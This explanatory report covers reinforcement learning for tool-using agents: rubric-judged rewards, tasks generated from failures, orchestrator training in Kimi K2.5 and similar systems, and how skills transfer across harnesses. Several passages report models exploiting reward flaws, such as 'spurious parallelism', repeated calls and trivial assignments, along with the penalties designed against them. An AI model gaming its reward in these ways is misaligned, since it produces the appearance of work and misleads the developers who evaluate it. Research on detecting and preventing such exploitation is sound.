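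The gains were much less consistent on new queries. Cheng and colleagues trained models on synthetic tasks and tested them on 1,000 separate queries. Qwen3-8B improved only from 34.4% to 36.4%, and a version trained on more examples of each type of task fell to 30.2%. Qwen2.5-7B improved more, from 13.4% to 25.8%.

An analysis of Qwen3-8B's errors gives some idea of what it learned. When it called the correct tool, it was more often wrong about inputs taken from the user's request than about inputs taken from earlier results. Training reduced the first kind of error from 14.7% to 12.7% and the second from 7.9% to 5.6%. The evidence on whether it learned to recover from errors is mixed. After training, fewer attempts ended after a call with a wrong input (22.1%, down from 24.8%), but more ended after a call to the wrong tool (16.6%, up from 12.9%).

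### Rubric scores and the Scale Labs experiment

Exact match, partial credit and the dependency graph all require reference calls, which are hard to write for a task that can be solved in many ways. A rubric instead lists what a good attempt should accomplish, and a judge model checks whether the attempt satisfies each item. A rubric for the mug task might require the agent to find the customer, find her last order and refund the blue mug. The attempt that refunds the green mug satisfies two of the three items.

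Stopping before the refund gets the same score. To distinguish the two, whoever writes the rubric would have to think to add that the agent must refund nothing else. The judge can also make mistakes, such as accepting the agent's statement that it has refunded the blue mug without checking which item number the agent used.

Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks involving tools such as calendars, email and customer databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each attempt based on its tool calls and their outputs, and the reward was the fraction of essential rubric items the attempt satisfied. Rewarding only complete success would have taught the model little, since more than 85% of the attempts didn't fully solve their tasks.

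They evaluated the model on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with many tools. Its pass rate rose from 7.7% to 17.3% when a pass required a score of at least 0.75, and from 15.8% to 31.9% when it required 0.50. The model's tool choices changed in several ways:

- It spread its calls across fewer tools and chose ones better suited to the task, such as a calculator for numerical questions.
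- It looked up records by their ID numbers instead of running loose text searches.
- It repeated fewer calls and more often entered the correct inputs on the first attempt.
- It usually ended by calling the tool that marks a task as finished, whereas the untrained model often ran until it reached the limit on steps.

Dumitru and colleagues don't give figures for these changes, and the trained model still failed more than four-fifths of the tasks at the higher threshold. In a sample trajectory of 14 calls, the model was asked to analyse a company's billing complaints and customer feedback. It used the right tools to look up a ticket, its first comment and the comment's author, but it had chosen the wrong ticket. For the feedback, it searched a financial database for a product name, picked an unrelated stock and requested its price history twice. The judge could still have given credit for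 the parts of the task that went well. Such partial credit helps with training, but it means that a useless final report can still get a moderate score.

### Building new tasks from failures

The choice of tasks matters as much as the reward. A fixed set becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model solves more of the tasks every time. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, generate new ones during training with a loop of three models:

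1. The solver, which is the model in training, attempts customer-service tasks for a simulated shop.
2. After every 12 batches of attempts, the controller reads a sample of failures and successes and describes the recurring mistakes.
3. The proposer finds a sequence of calls that works in the simulated shop and writes a customer's request to fit it, in a way that invites one of those mistakes. It adds up to 10 tasks at a time.
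4. The solver trains on the old and new tasks together, and its next failures go back to the controller.

For example, if the solver kept refunding the wrong mug, the proposer would write requests involving several similar mugs. Every new task has a known solution because the proposer starts from tool calls that work.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, raising its success rate on Tau2-Bench Retail from 66.4% to 74.9%, compared with 69.0% after reinforcement learning on a general set of tasks. The share of tasks it completed in all three tries rose from 43.2% to 51.2%.

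The difference was larger when the model had already learned from demonstrations, which raised its success rate to 74.3%. Training on general tasks then reduced it to 68.1%, while training on tasks built from failures raised it to 78.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on general tasks can push a capable model into repeating calls or exploiting flaws in the reward. To discourage this, they subtract 0.15 from the reward for each consecutive identical call, 0.1 for a call in the wrong format, and 0.5 if the model changes a customer's record without confirming the customer's identity.

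Early in training, the solver often left out a required call. Later, it more often chose the right action but failed to ask for the customer's confirmation first. The method's main weakness is that the controller can only respond to mistakes that appear in its sample. A rare but serious error may never appear there, so developers would still have to write some tests by hand. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on the retail tasks.

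### Kimi K2.5: training a model to create sub-agents

The tool can also be another language model, which takes instructions in ordinary language as its input. The calling model then has to decide how to divide the task, which model should do each part and what information to give it. These decisions used to follow fixed rules in orchestration code, but reinforcement learning can train the calling model to make them.

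*Kimi K2.5* describes how Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator for its Agent Swarm:

1. Moonshot supplies the frozen sub-agents, which are saved versions of the model from earlier in training. It starts with small ones to save computing time and later switches to larger ones.
2. The orchestrator receives a task that a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limit, such as searching many independent sources. The prompt doesn't tell it to work in parallel.
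3. At each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or creates a group of sub-agents and writes each one's assignment. The sub-agents in a group run at the same time.
4. Their reports enter the orchestrator's context as tool results.
5. Moonshot scores the attempt and updates only the orchestrator's weights.

The reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

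The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the whole task. Trained on this part alone, the orchestrator may learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse." The first part therefore rewards it for creating sub-agents. The orchestrator can easily exploit this reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work usefully ("spurious parallelism"), so the second part rewards assignments that the sub-agents complete. An orchestrator could presumably exploit that too, by handing out trivial assignments. But Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the result.

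Moonshot also limits each attempt by its "critical steps," which measure how long it takes when sub-agents work in parallel:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps and sub-agent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$. The number of critical steps is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the task is to find the populations of 40 cities, at five steps per city. One agent working alone needs 200 steps. If the orchestrator spends one step creating eight sub-agents with five cities each, the stage takes $1 + 25 = 26$ critical steps. If it instead gives 33 cities to one sub-agent and one city to each of the other seven, the stage takes 166. Adding eight more sub-agents with nothing useful to do to the even split leaves its total at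 26.

So creating needless sub-agents has no benefit under this limit, but no penalty either, because critical steps measure time rather than total computation, which a swarm can easily increase.

On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% compared with 72.7% for a single agent, and Moonshot reports that the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster in such searches. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent 60.6%. But a single agent that discarded old material from its context scored 74.9%, so much of the swarm's advantage on that test may come from giving each sub-agent a fresh context.

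### ToolOrchestra and the Conductor

Kimi K2.5 directs versions of itself. Two projects from late 2025 instead trained small models to direct larger ones from several companies.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to choose one call at a time, for up to 50 turns. The model can search the web, run code, or call other models, ranging from small mathematics specialists to GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. As with the multiplied reward in *OTC*, a wrong answer earns zero, however little it cost to produce. A correct answer earns more if it cost less, took less time, and used the tools that the user said they preferred.

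The table compares the trained orchestrator with other models on Humanity's Last Exam. The costs are averages over that test and a second one:

| Model in charge | Tools | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic tools such as search and code | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B before training | Basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
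| Qwen3-8B after training | Basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |

Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% with basic tools, so most of its final score depended on calling stronger models. Before training, it relied heavily on GPT-5. Training added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. GPT-5 is a strong model but evidently not a good orchestrator, since it did worse when it could call other models because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

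The lead over single models didn't last long. In February 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 51.8% on the text questions of the same exam, using tools but no swarm of agents. Orchestration can still be useful, since an orchestrator could call the newer model too, but its value depends on which models are available and how they differ.

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a model with 7 billion weights, the Conductor, to write the whole plan before any work begins. The plan consists of three lists of up to five entries each, which give the instructions for each step, the model that will carry it out, and the earlier results to include in that model's input. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it, with the first model's answer included in the second's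 input. In the notation used earlier, the third list partly fills the role of $H$, because it determines what goes into another model's input.

The reward is 0 if software can't read the lists, 0.5 if the plan runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is correct. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor with only 960 problems and 200 training steps. Averaged over seven tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, it scored 77.3%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of the models it directed. GPT-5 answered alone while the Conductor combined several calls, but in a separate comparison the Conductor also beat models that could revise their own answers up to five times.

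Although the reward didn't penalise extra calls, the Conductor's plans averaged about three steps. It typically used one or two for multiple-choice questions and three or four for programming. A version with 3 billion weights learned to select the same models but scored lower, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to the weaker instructions it wrote for them.

The two projects don't share a benchmark, so we can't tell from their scores which approach is better. Su and colleagues' orchestrator can change course after every result, and its reward includes cost. The Conductor can't respond if its first step goes wrong, although Nielsen and colleagues partly fixed this by letting it call itself to revise a finished plan. This raised its average on three tests from 61.9% to 63.0%. Planning everything first seems adequate for self-contained exam questions but poorly suited to research, where an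 early search can change what the agent needs to find next.

In *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator sets one intermediate goal, plans the steps towards it, assigns them to frozen agents and looks at the results before setting the next goal. During training, the software returns to a goal or plan, has the orchestrator write an alternative and compares what follows from each. This resembles the comparison of matching states in GiGPO, except that the software creates the matches rather than relying on ones that happen to occur.

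The reward for each decision also depends on how much evidence there is. A plan that led to success in its only trial gets a performance reward of 0.83, while one that succeeded in four trials out of four gets 0.996. A single lucky result from an unreliable sub-agent therefore has less influence. Liu and colleagues report scores 0.7 to 3.8 points above the strongest competing methods on seven benchmarks.

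## What the model learns about its harness, and what transfers

A model learns to use tools by practising with particular ones in a particular harness, but the developer who deploys it may use a different harness. Any general judgement it learns, such as when a search is worth making or how to recover from an error, should help in any harness. But the model may also learn habits that fit one interface. After thousands of searches with a tool called `search` and a field called `query`, it may perform worse when a new harness offers the same search engine as `find_pages`.

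Both kinds of learning raise the reward during training. In the notation used earlier, the model chooses its action with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid H(c_t, T))$, where $H$ builds the model's input and $T$ holds the tool schemas and instructions. If $H$ and $T$ never change, a model that has memorised a schema scores as well as one that reads it before each call, so the difference appears only when the harness changes.

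### Trained-in schemas

Anthropic describes the schemas for its own client tools, such as the shell and file-editing tools, as "trained-in." According to its documentation, Claude uses these tools more reliably than a developer's own versions of them, and handles failed calls better.

If Claude calls Anthropic's shell tool more reliably than a developer's own, some of what it has learned is specific to the interface. Both tools can run the same commands, so deciding when to run one takes the same judgement. Any difference in reliability has to come from the tool's name, its input fields or the form of its results. Anthropic publishes no measurements of this difference, so developers can't tell whether a custom tool would fail slightly or much more often.

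Two experiments from autumn 2026 measured transfer between harnesses in smaller, openly available models. One found almost no benefit on an unseen harness, and the other found a large benefit.

### Replaying recorded attempts from four harnesses

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B to fix software bugs with four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They first fine-tuned the model on successful attempts from all four. They then applied reinforcement learning offline, going once through 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks, and the model made no new attempts during this stage.

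They compared two ways of calculating the advantage. One compares each attempt only with others at the same task in the same harness, and the other compares it with attempts at that task in all four harnesses. Suppose four attempts at a bug succeed with OpenHands and four fail with Aider. The rewards within each harness are identical, so the first method gives every attempt an advantage of zero. Pooling these eight attempts gives a mean reward and standard deviation of 0.5, so each OpenHands attempt gets +1 and each Aider attempt gets −1.

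Pooling attempts across harnesses gives a training signal for more of the data. In the actual set, 55.1% of the attempts had an advantage of zero when compared within a harness, and none did when pooled. But some of the pooled signal reflects the harness rather than the model's decisions. An attempt may get +1 because OpenHands makes the bug easier to fix, and training then reinforces everything the model did in that attempt, including habits that only make sense in OpenHands.

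Le and colleagues tested the models on 500 other bugs from SWE-Bench Verified. The fine-tuned model solved an average of 5.70% of them across the four training harnesses. Reinforcement learning raised that average by 0.48 percentage points with comparison within harnesses and by 0.77 points with pooling. On a fifth, minimal harness that the model had never used, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, respectively.

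This is weak evidence that the gains failed to transfer, because they were small to begin with. With eight attempts per bug, the test on the unseen harness could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.9 to 1.1 points, so it could easily have missed the gain even if the full 0.77 points had carried over. Even on the training harnesses, the interval for the pooled method included zero once Le and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

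The harness had a much clearer effect. Averaged over six versions of the model, the success rate was 9.27% with OpenHands and 2.14% with Aider. The harness also changed what the model did. Le and colleagues sorted the model's actions into categories such as searching, editing and testing, then scored how much the mix of actions differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Changing the harness gave scores of 0.17 to 0.35, while reinforcement learning with pooling, measured within one harness, gave scores of at most 0.003.

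A second model, Seed-Coder-8B, worked very badly with some harnesses. It solved 5.0% of the bugs with the minimal harness, slightly more than the 4.1% that Qwen3-8B solved before any of this training. With SWE-agent it solved 0.6%, compared with 4.0% for Qwen3-8B. With OpenHands and Qwen Code, every attempt ended in a harness error and produced no fix.

### Practising with 18 versions of a harness

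Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built variety into the training deliberately. They divided a harness into five components and made three versions of each. The table gives the plainest version of each component and the most heavily altered one:

| Component | Plainest version | Most altered version |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules presented through a story and a role |
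| Tool interface | Clear names, such as `execute_bash` | Names that reveal nothing, plus extra tools that don't work |
| Tool results | Raw output | Output surrounded by technical metadata |
| Context | The full history | The last three turns, with a summary of the rest in a separate file |
| Workflow | No fixed procedure | Plan first, then check progress every three steps |

The underlying tools and tasks stay the same. With three versions of each component, there are $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses.

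Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of them, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different components appeared equally often. For example, the meaningless tool names appear twice with the full history, twice with each kind of shortened history, and so on. Two components have $3 \times 3 = 9$ pairs of versions, so the number of harnesses has to be a multiple of 9. A standard lower bound for such designs is

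$$N \geq 1 + M(L-1)$$

where $M$ is the number of components and $L$ is the number of versions of each. Here it gives $1 + 5 \times 2 = 11$, which rules out 9 and makes 18 the smallest possible size.

Training was online, so each update used fresh attempts by the current model. Over 300 updates, the model made 38,400 attempts at tasks such as finding, editing and organising files. Each task appeared in two successive updates with two similar harnesses, so the model had to solve it through slightly different interfaces.

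Bai and colleagues then tested the models on 18 other combinations from the 243, and on Claude Code, which none of them had used in training. These are the average scores over three benchmarks for models trained with GRPO:

| Model | Training | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | One harness | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 |
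| Qwen3-30B | None | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | One harness | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18 harnesses | 44.4 | 41.2 |

Taking both kinds of test together, varied training raised the smaller model's average from 29.81 with one harness to 39.04.

Claude Code is a harder test of transfer than the "unseen" combinations. The model has already practised with every component version in those combinations, while Claude Code is a separate product with its own prompt and tools. Training on one harness raised the smaller model's score in Claude Code by about 4 points, while training on 18 raised it by nearly 13.

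Two of the scores on Claude Code were lower after single-harness training than before it. The smaller model fell from 6.78 to 5.79 on a benchmark of professional tasks, and the larger one from 51.48 to 50.25 on a benchmark of everyday office and programming work. Drops of about a point could be chance. But the models trained on 18 harnesses scored 14.83 and 59.78 on the same tests, so large gains were possible that single-harness training did not produce.

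One benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the larger model had learned about its interface. After training on the plainest harness, the model scored 59.8 with that harness and 48.1 with the unseen combinations. After training on 18 harnesses, it scored 59.6 and 58.6. The unseen combinations are probably harder to use, because they have meaningless names and useless extra tools, but training on varied harnesses removed almost all of the gap and lowered the model's score on the plain harness by only 0.2 points.

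Training on varied harnesses probably helps by making shortcuts unreliable. A model that writes `execute_bash` out of habit to run commands will fail when the tool has a meaningless name, but one that reads the tool descriptions will succeed with either name. Bai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade the models' behaviour, and the largest improvements over single-harness training were in keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors.

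### How much variety is needed

The advantage of training on many harnesses rather than one depends heavily on which one is used. Bai and colleagues' main comparison used the plainest harness, which was the worst of the four they tried. Another had less obvious tool names, useless extra tools, a severely shortened history and compulsory planning. A 4-billion-weight model trained only on that harness scored 36.1 on Claude Code, close to the 37.2 from training on 18 harnesses. On the unseen combinations it scored 35.8, well below the 40.9 from the broader training. Much of the benefit on Claude Code may therefore come from practising under awkward conditions, which a single well-chosen harness can provide.

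Training on a few harnesses can also give most of the benefit. On the two benchmarks where Bai and colleagues compared this, training on three harnesses that together included every version of every component gave about three-quarters of the improvement on Claude Code. Training on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training on 18 for the same number of updates, perhaps because the model had too little practice with each one.

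Both models scored lower after reinforcement learning with a complex, commercial-style product than with the 18 simpler harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained them through OpenClaw, a full-featured open-source agent, and tested them on Claude Code, where the smaller model scored 33.4 and the larger one 36.3. Supervised fine-tuning on OpenClaw trajectories did slightly better than reinforcement learning, at 35.1 and 38.1.

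### Why the two experiments differ

Bai and colleagues compared training on many harnesses with training on one. Le and colleagues measured what reinforcement learning added to a model that had already been fine-tuned on all four harnesses. They had no model trained on only one harness, so their results can't show whether variety helped.

The earlier fine-tuning had raised the average success rate only from 5.55% to 5.70%, so it's unlikely that the later gains were small because the model had already learned what it could from the harnesses. Neither stage of training taught the model very much, and the tiny changes in its actions also suggest this.

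A more likely explanation is that the model trained online rather than on recorded attempts. When a model trains online, each improvement changes what it experiences next. For example, once it can use an unfamiliar editing tool, its next attempts get as far as running the tests, and it can start learning from the results. Recorded attempts only go as far as the earlier model got. Le and colleagues collected new attempts once, halfway through training, and the success rate on the unseen harness was only 0.13 points higher than without them. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because one refresh is much less than 300 rounds of new attempts.

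The tasks also gave the two models different amounts to learn from. Le and colleagues started with 1,008 programming tasks, but their model failed most of them in every harness, and only 183 had both successes and failures to compare. Bai and colleagues used 13,500 tasks of a kind their models could complete more often. When a model solves about one bug in twenty, training has few successes to reinforce.

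These results suggest that varied practice can teach skills that transfer, but that mixing several harnesses into a fixed set of recordings is not enough. To separate the causes, researchers could apply Bai and colleagues' online method to the programming tasks and train a second model on a single harness for comparison.

Other projects suggest that training on one harness transfers only partly. According to Le and colleagues, the OpenForgeRL project trained a model on a harness called ZeroClaw, and its score rose on two harnesses it had not trained on, by 3.3 points on OpenClaw and 4.6 points on Codex. When the training included all three harnesses, the gains were 9.5 and 20.3 points respectively. Part of that increase comes from practising on the harnesses used in the test.

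Training a model to copy demonstrations can make it depend even more on its harness. In an Orchard project experiment that Le and colleagues also describe, models fine-tuned on trajectories from one programming harness solved 53.5–57.9% of bugs with that harness but only 19.0–28.0% with a different one. When the interface changed, the models could not use, or at least did not use, much of what they had learned about fixing bugs.

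### Separating the model from the harness

Studies that leave the weights alone and change only the harness measure how much a finished model depends on its surroundings. For this they need a way to divide up the credit. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

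Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how much better or worse model $m$ does than average, and $\beta_h$ is the same for harness $h$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is how much better or worse model $m$ does in harness $h$ than $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$. The last term is variation between repeated runs.

The distinction between $\beta_h$ and $\gamma_{mh}$ matters when asking what a model has learned. A harness that throws away important search results will hurt nearly every model, which lowers $\beta_h$. A schema that only one model has practised with will help only that model, which raises $\gamma_{mh}$. But the interaction doesn't measure habit alone, because a weak model may also benefit more than a strong one from, say, a reminder of its plan. A habit that all the models share will show up in $\beta_h$ instead.

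Wang and colleagues ran five openly available models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

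Many of these differences came from whether the agent finished and wrote down an answer, rather than from how well it reasoned about a patient. On the two kinds of task where Wang and colleagues could measure this, the share of attempts that ended in an answer differed between harnesses by as much as 54 percentage points for the same model. On questions that the model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

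Wang and colleagues also found a clear case of a habit that didn't suit the harness. They built a harness that hid the task tools behind a search function, so the model had to find a tool and then run it through a general function called `tool_call`. The models tended to call the tool directly by name instead, and the harness rejected the call. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had evidently learned that it could call any tool it could see, did this in 95 of 96 attempts at one set of tasks. Its score didn't change, but it used three times as many tokens.

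### When one model fails in one harness

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses across ten models. Its general tasks are 274 realistic jobs, such as updating records or preparing a report. A program checks the finished files and gives partial credit. For nine of the models, the best harness scored 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100 higher than the worst.

For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 39.2 points. It scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Qwen averaged 52.8 across all harnesses, Goose averaged 62.5 across all models, and the overall average was 65.0. If the two effects simply added up, the expected score for the pair would be

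$$52.8 + 62.5 - 65.0 = 50.3$$

The actual score was about 24 points lower, so the poor result came mainly from a mismatch between the model and the harness, rather than from both being weak.

The trajectories explain part of it. Goose offers a shell and a tool for reading images, but no separate tool for reading text files. In the 261 trajectories that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't have, and 68 of those were to `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a tool for reading text files, and Qwen made no calls to missing tools there. Other models in Goose read the files through the shell.

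That looks like a habit from training, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the calls occurred on only 33 tasks. In other attempts, Qwen worked out what to do but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote the plan or the files. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness only once, so smaller differences between pairs may be chance, but a gap of 39 points over 274 tasks is too large to be chance.

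Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). This is consistent with stronger models being better at working out an unfamiliar interface, but ten models provide only suggestive evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, yet the share of tasks it completed in full still varied by 9 percentage points between harnesses.

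### Do models work best in their makers' harnesses?

If training gives a model habits that fit its maker's harness, the model should do best in that harness. Yao and colleagues found little sign of this for OpenAI's models. On the general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each scored lower in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in five of the six other harnesses. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did only slightly better there. But on 26 tasks involving images and other media, Codex was the best harness for both Sol and Terra.

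One explanation is that Codex is designed mainly for programming, while many of the general tasks are office work. Yao and colleagues also cite another benchmark, AgencyBench, on which commercial models performed best in their own companies' harnesses. The advantage may therefore exist only for some kinds of work.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested the question on 36 long research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in each model's own harness and in OpenCode, with three attempts per task. The three models ranked in the same order in every setting.

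Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code, but it was also 0.046 higher in OpenCode, which Kimi's developer did not make. Familiarity with its own harness could therefore account for at most about 0.01 of the improvement. GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern, with gains of 0.019 in its own harness and 0.014 in OpenCode. The best of three attempts changed very little for any of the models, so the harness mainly affected how consistently they reached a good result.

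### Reconciling the measurements

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for the importance of the harness. They argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice between leading models of similar ability does. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 software bugs in three harnesses. The minimal harness could not shorten the context or retry a failed call. The fullest one compressed the context, checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state after a mistake.

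Switching from the worst harness to the best raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while switching models within one harness changed them by 2.5 to 5.0 points. On average, changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but these reversals deserve less weight because the models were often only a point or two apart and each score came from just 200 attempts.

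This result seems to contradict both the medical study, where the model mattered most, and Li and colleagues' finding that rankings held, but all three results depend on what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, which makes the model's share of the variance small and the harness's share large. Li and colleagues compared four finished products, each of which already handles errors and long contexts reasonably well.

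In the medical study, whether the harness or the model appeared to matter more depended on which models were included. On the questions about long patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when they counted all five models, but 1.45 times as much when they counted only the three in their main comparison.

A percentage such as 58% or 12% therefore describes a particular set of models and harnesses, and is weak evidence about agents in general. A developer with a poor harness may well gain more by repairing it than by choosing the better of two leading models. Replacing a good harness with another will usually bring a smaller gain, unless the model and harness are a bad match. The average score can also hide a difference that matters to the user. When Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model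 instead of one harness for all, average scores hardly changed, but the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.5 percentage points.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, likewise found that the ranking of harnesses varied between models and between benchmarks. They recommend measuring separately whether an agent solved the task and whether it finished normally with a result that could be graded. An agent can finish normally with a wrong answer, or fix a bug and then crash. Training a model to use a new harness properly may help it finish normally without making it better at solving tasks.

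### Training for many harnesses or fitting one

A company that sells a model to many developers can't know which harnesses they will use, so it has good reason to vary the harness during training. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, according to Le and colleagues. They also describe HarnessBandit, which chooses a harness for each training batch. It favours harnesses that still produce large advantages and whose weight updates point in a similar direction to those from other harnesses. This could avoid unnecessary training on a harness the model has already mastered, or on one where what it learns doesn't transfer.

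Training should also vary what a tool does while keeping its name the same. Renaming a tool teaches the model to look for the right one, but a familiar name with different behavior is more dangerous. Suppose `delete` moves a file to the recycling bin in the training harness but erases it permanently in the deployment harness. A model that relies on the name will make a valid call that erases a file it expected to be recoverable. Developers could state the tool's current behavior in its description and reward the model for taking it into account.

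A company that runs one model in one harness has less need for generality and can train the model through that harness, as the Polar project did with four programming harnesses. Polar's gains depended on how well the model already fitted each harness. Besides the large gain with Codex and the tiny one with Qwen Code, the success rate rose by 4.8 points with Claude Code and 6.2 with a harness called Pi. The risk is that a new version of the harness will use different tool names or shorten the context differently, which would make it partly a new harness for the model.

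An adapter makes this kind of fitting cheaper and easier to undo. It is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones frozen. In the common low-rank form, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. A provider could keep one copy of the main model and load a different adapter for each harness. The adapter could learn an editor's exact input format, for instance, while the main weights kept their more general judgement about when to edit. But nothing in the training forces that division. An adapter can pick up general skills that are lost when the developer removes it, or habits that make the model worse at other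 tasks.

Often the easiest fix is to change the interface instead of the model. Developers can use a schema the model has already learned, as Anthropic recommends, or add a tool that it keeps trying to call. Adding a `read_file` tool to Goose would have handled nearly all of Qwen's calls to missing tools. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a model finds a tool through search, the harness should let it call the tool directly by name.

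Software can also search for such changes automatically, but the gains may not carry over either. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study LongCat-2.0's failures on three tasks and revise the harness over four rounds. The new harness included instructions to identify what the grader rewarded, try a bigger change when progress stalled, and save the best result. It raised LongCat-2.0's average score by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones. It raised GPT-5.5's average by 0.03 on similar tasks. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

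Testing a remedy only in the training harness can't distinguish general skill from memorised habits. A simple check is to rename the tools, reorder their input fields and reword the error messages, without changing what any tool does, then run the same tasks again. If the score falls sharply, the model was relying on memorised details of the interface. Le and colleagues' results suggest making this test large, since their 500 bugs with eight attempts each were too few to detect differences smaller than about one point.

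## The argument that trained models make orchestration code unnecessary

Orchestration code is the part of an agent's harness that uses written rules to decide which step or tool comes next. Some people who build agents expect to need less and less of it, because they think trained models will make those decisions better.

### Four premises

Josh Tobin and Isa Fulford, who led OpenAI's Deep Research, made this argument in early 2025 in a Sequoia Capital podcast episode titled *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had earlier worked at a startup that built agents as a graph of operations, where people fixed the overall sequence of steps and language models made choices at some nodes. Deep Research had no such graph. OpenAI trained the model on hard browsing tasks, with a browser and a Python tool.

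*The Model is the Product* (Doria, 2025), an essay by a developer at the AI company Pleias, extended the argument to agents in general, and McAteer took it further in August 2026. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. **Written workflows fail on cases their authors did not foresee.** Tobin found that graphs were a quick way to build a prototype but soon broke down in real use.
2. **Training on outcomes finds better decision policies than people write.** Tobin's reason is that "you get what you optimize for". Nobody had trained the models in his startup's graphs for the decisions they had to make there.
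3. **Trained policies improve with more training, while people have to rebuild workflows.** Tobin says that as the field progresses, models usually find better solutions than people do.
4. **What harnesses still do is mostly compensation for weak models.** McAteer writes that models keep absorbing the harness into their weights and engineers keep deleting the absorbed parts. He expects the remaining harness to manage human attention.

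The first three premises are reasons to train a model, and only the fourth implies that the code will disappear. The argument's supporters allow for exceptions. Fulford recommends a graph for workflows that are quite predictable, and McAteer cites a benchmark on which one model scored from 52.4 to 76.2 depending on the harness.

### Premise 1: unforeseen cases

Web research fits the first premise well, because each page can change what the agent should look for next. Fulford doubts that anyone could write a script as flexible as the trained model. The premise fits a shop's refunds less well, because nearly all of them need the same three tool calls.

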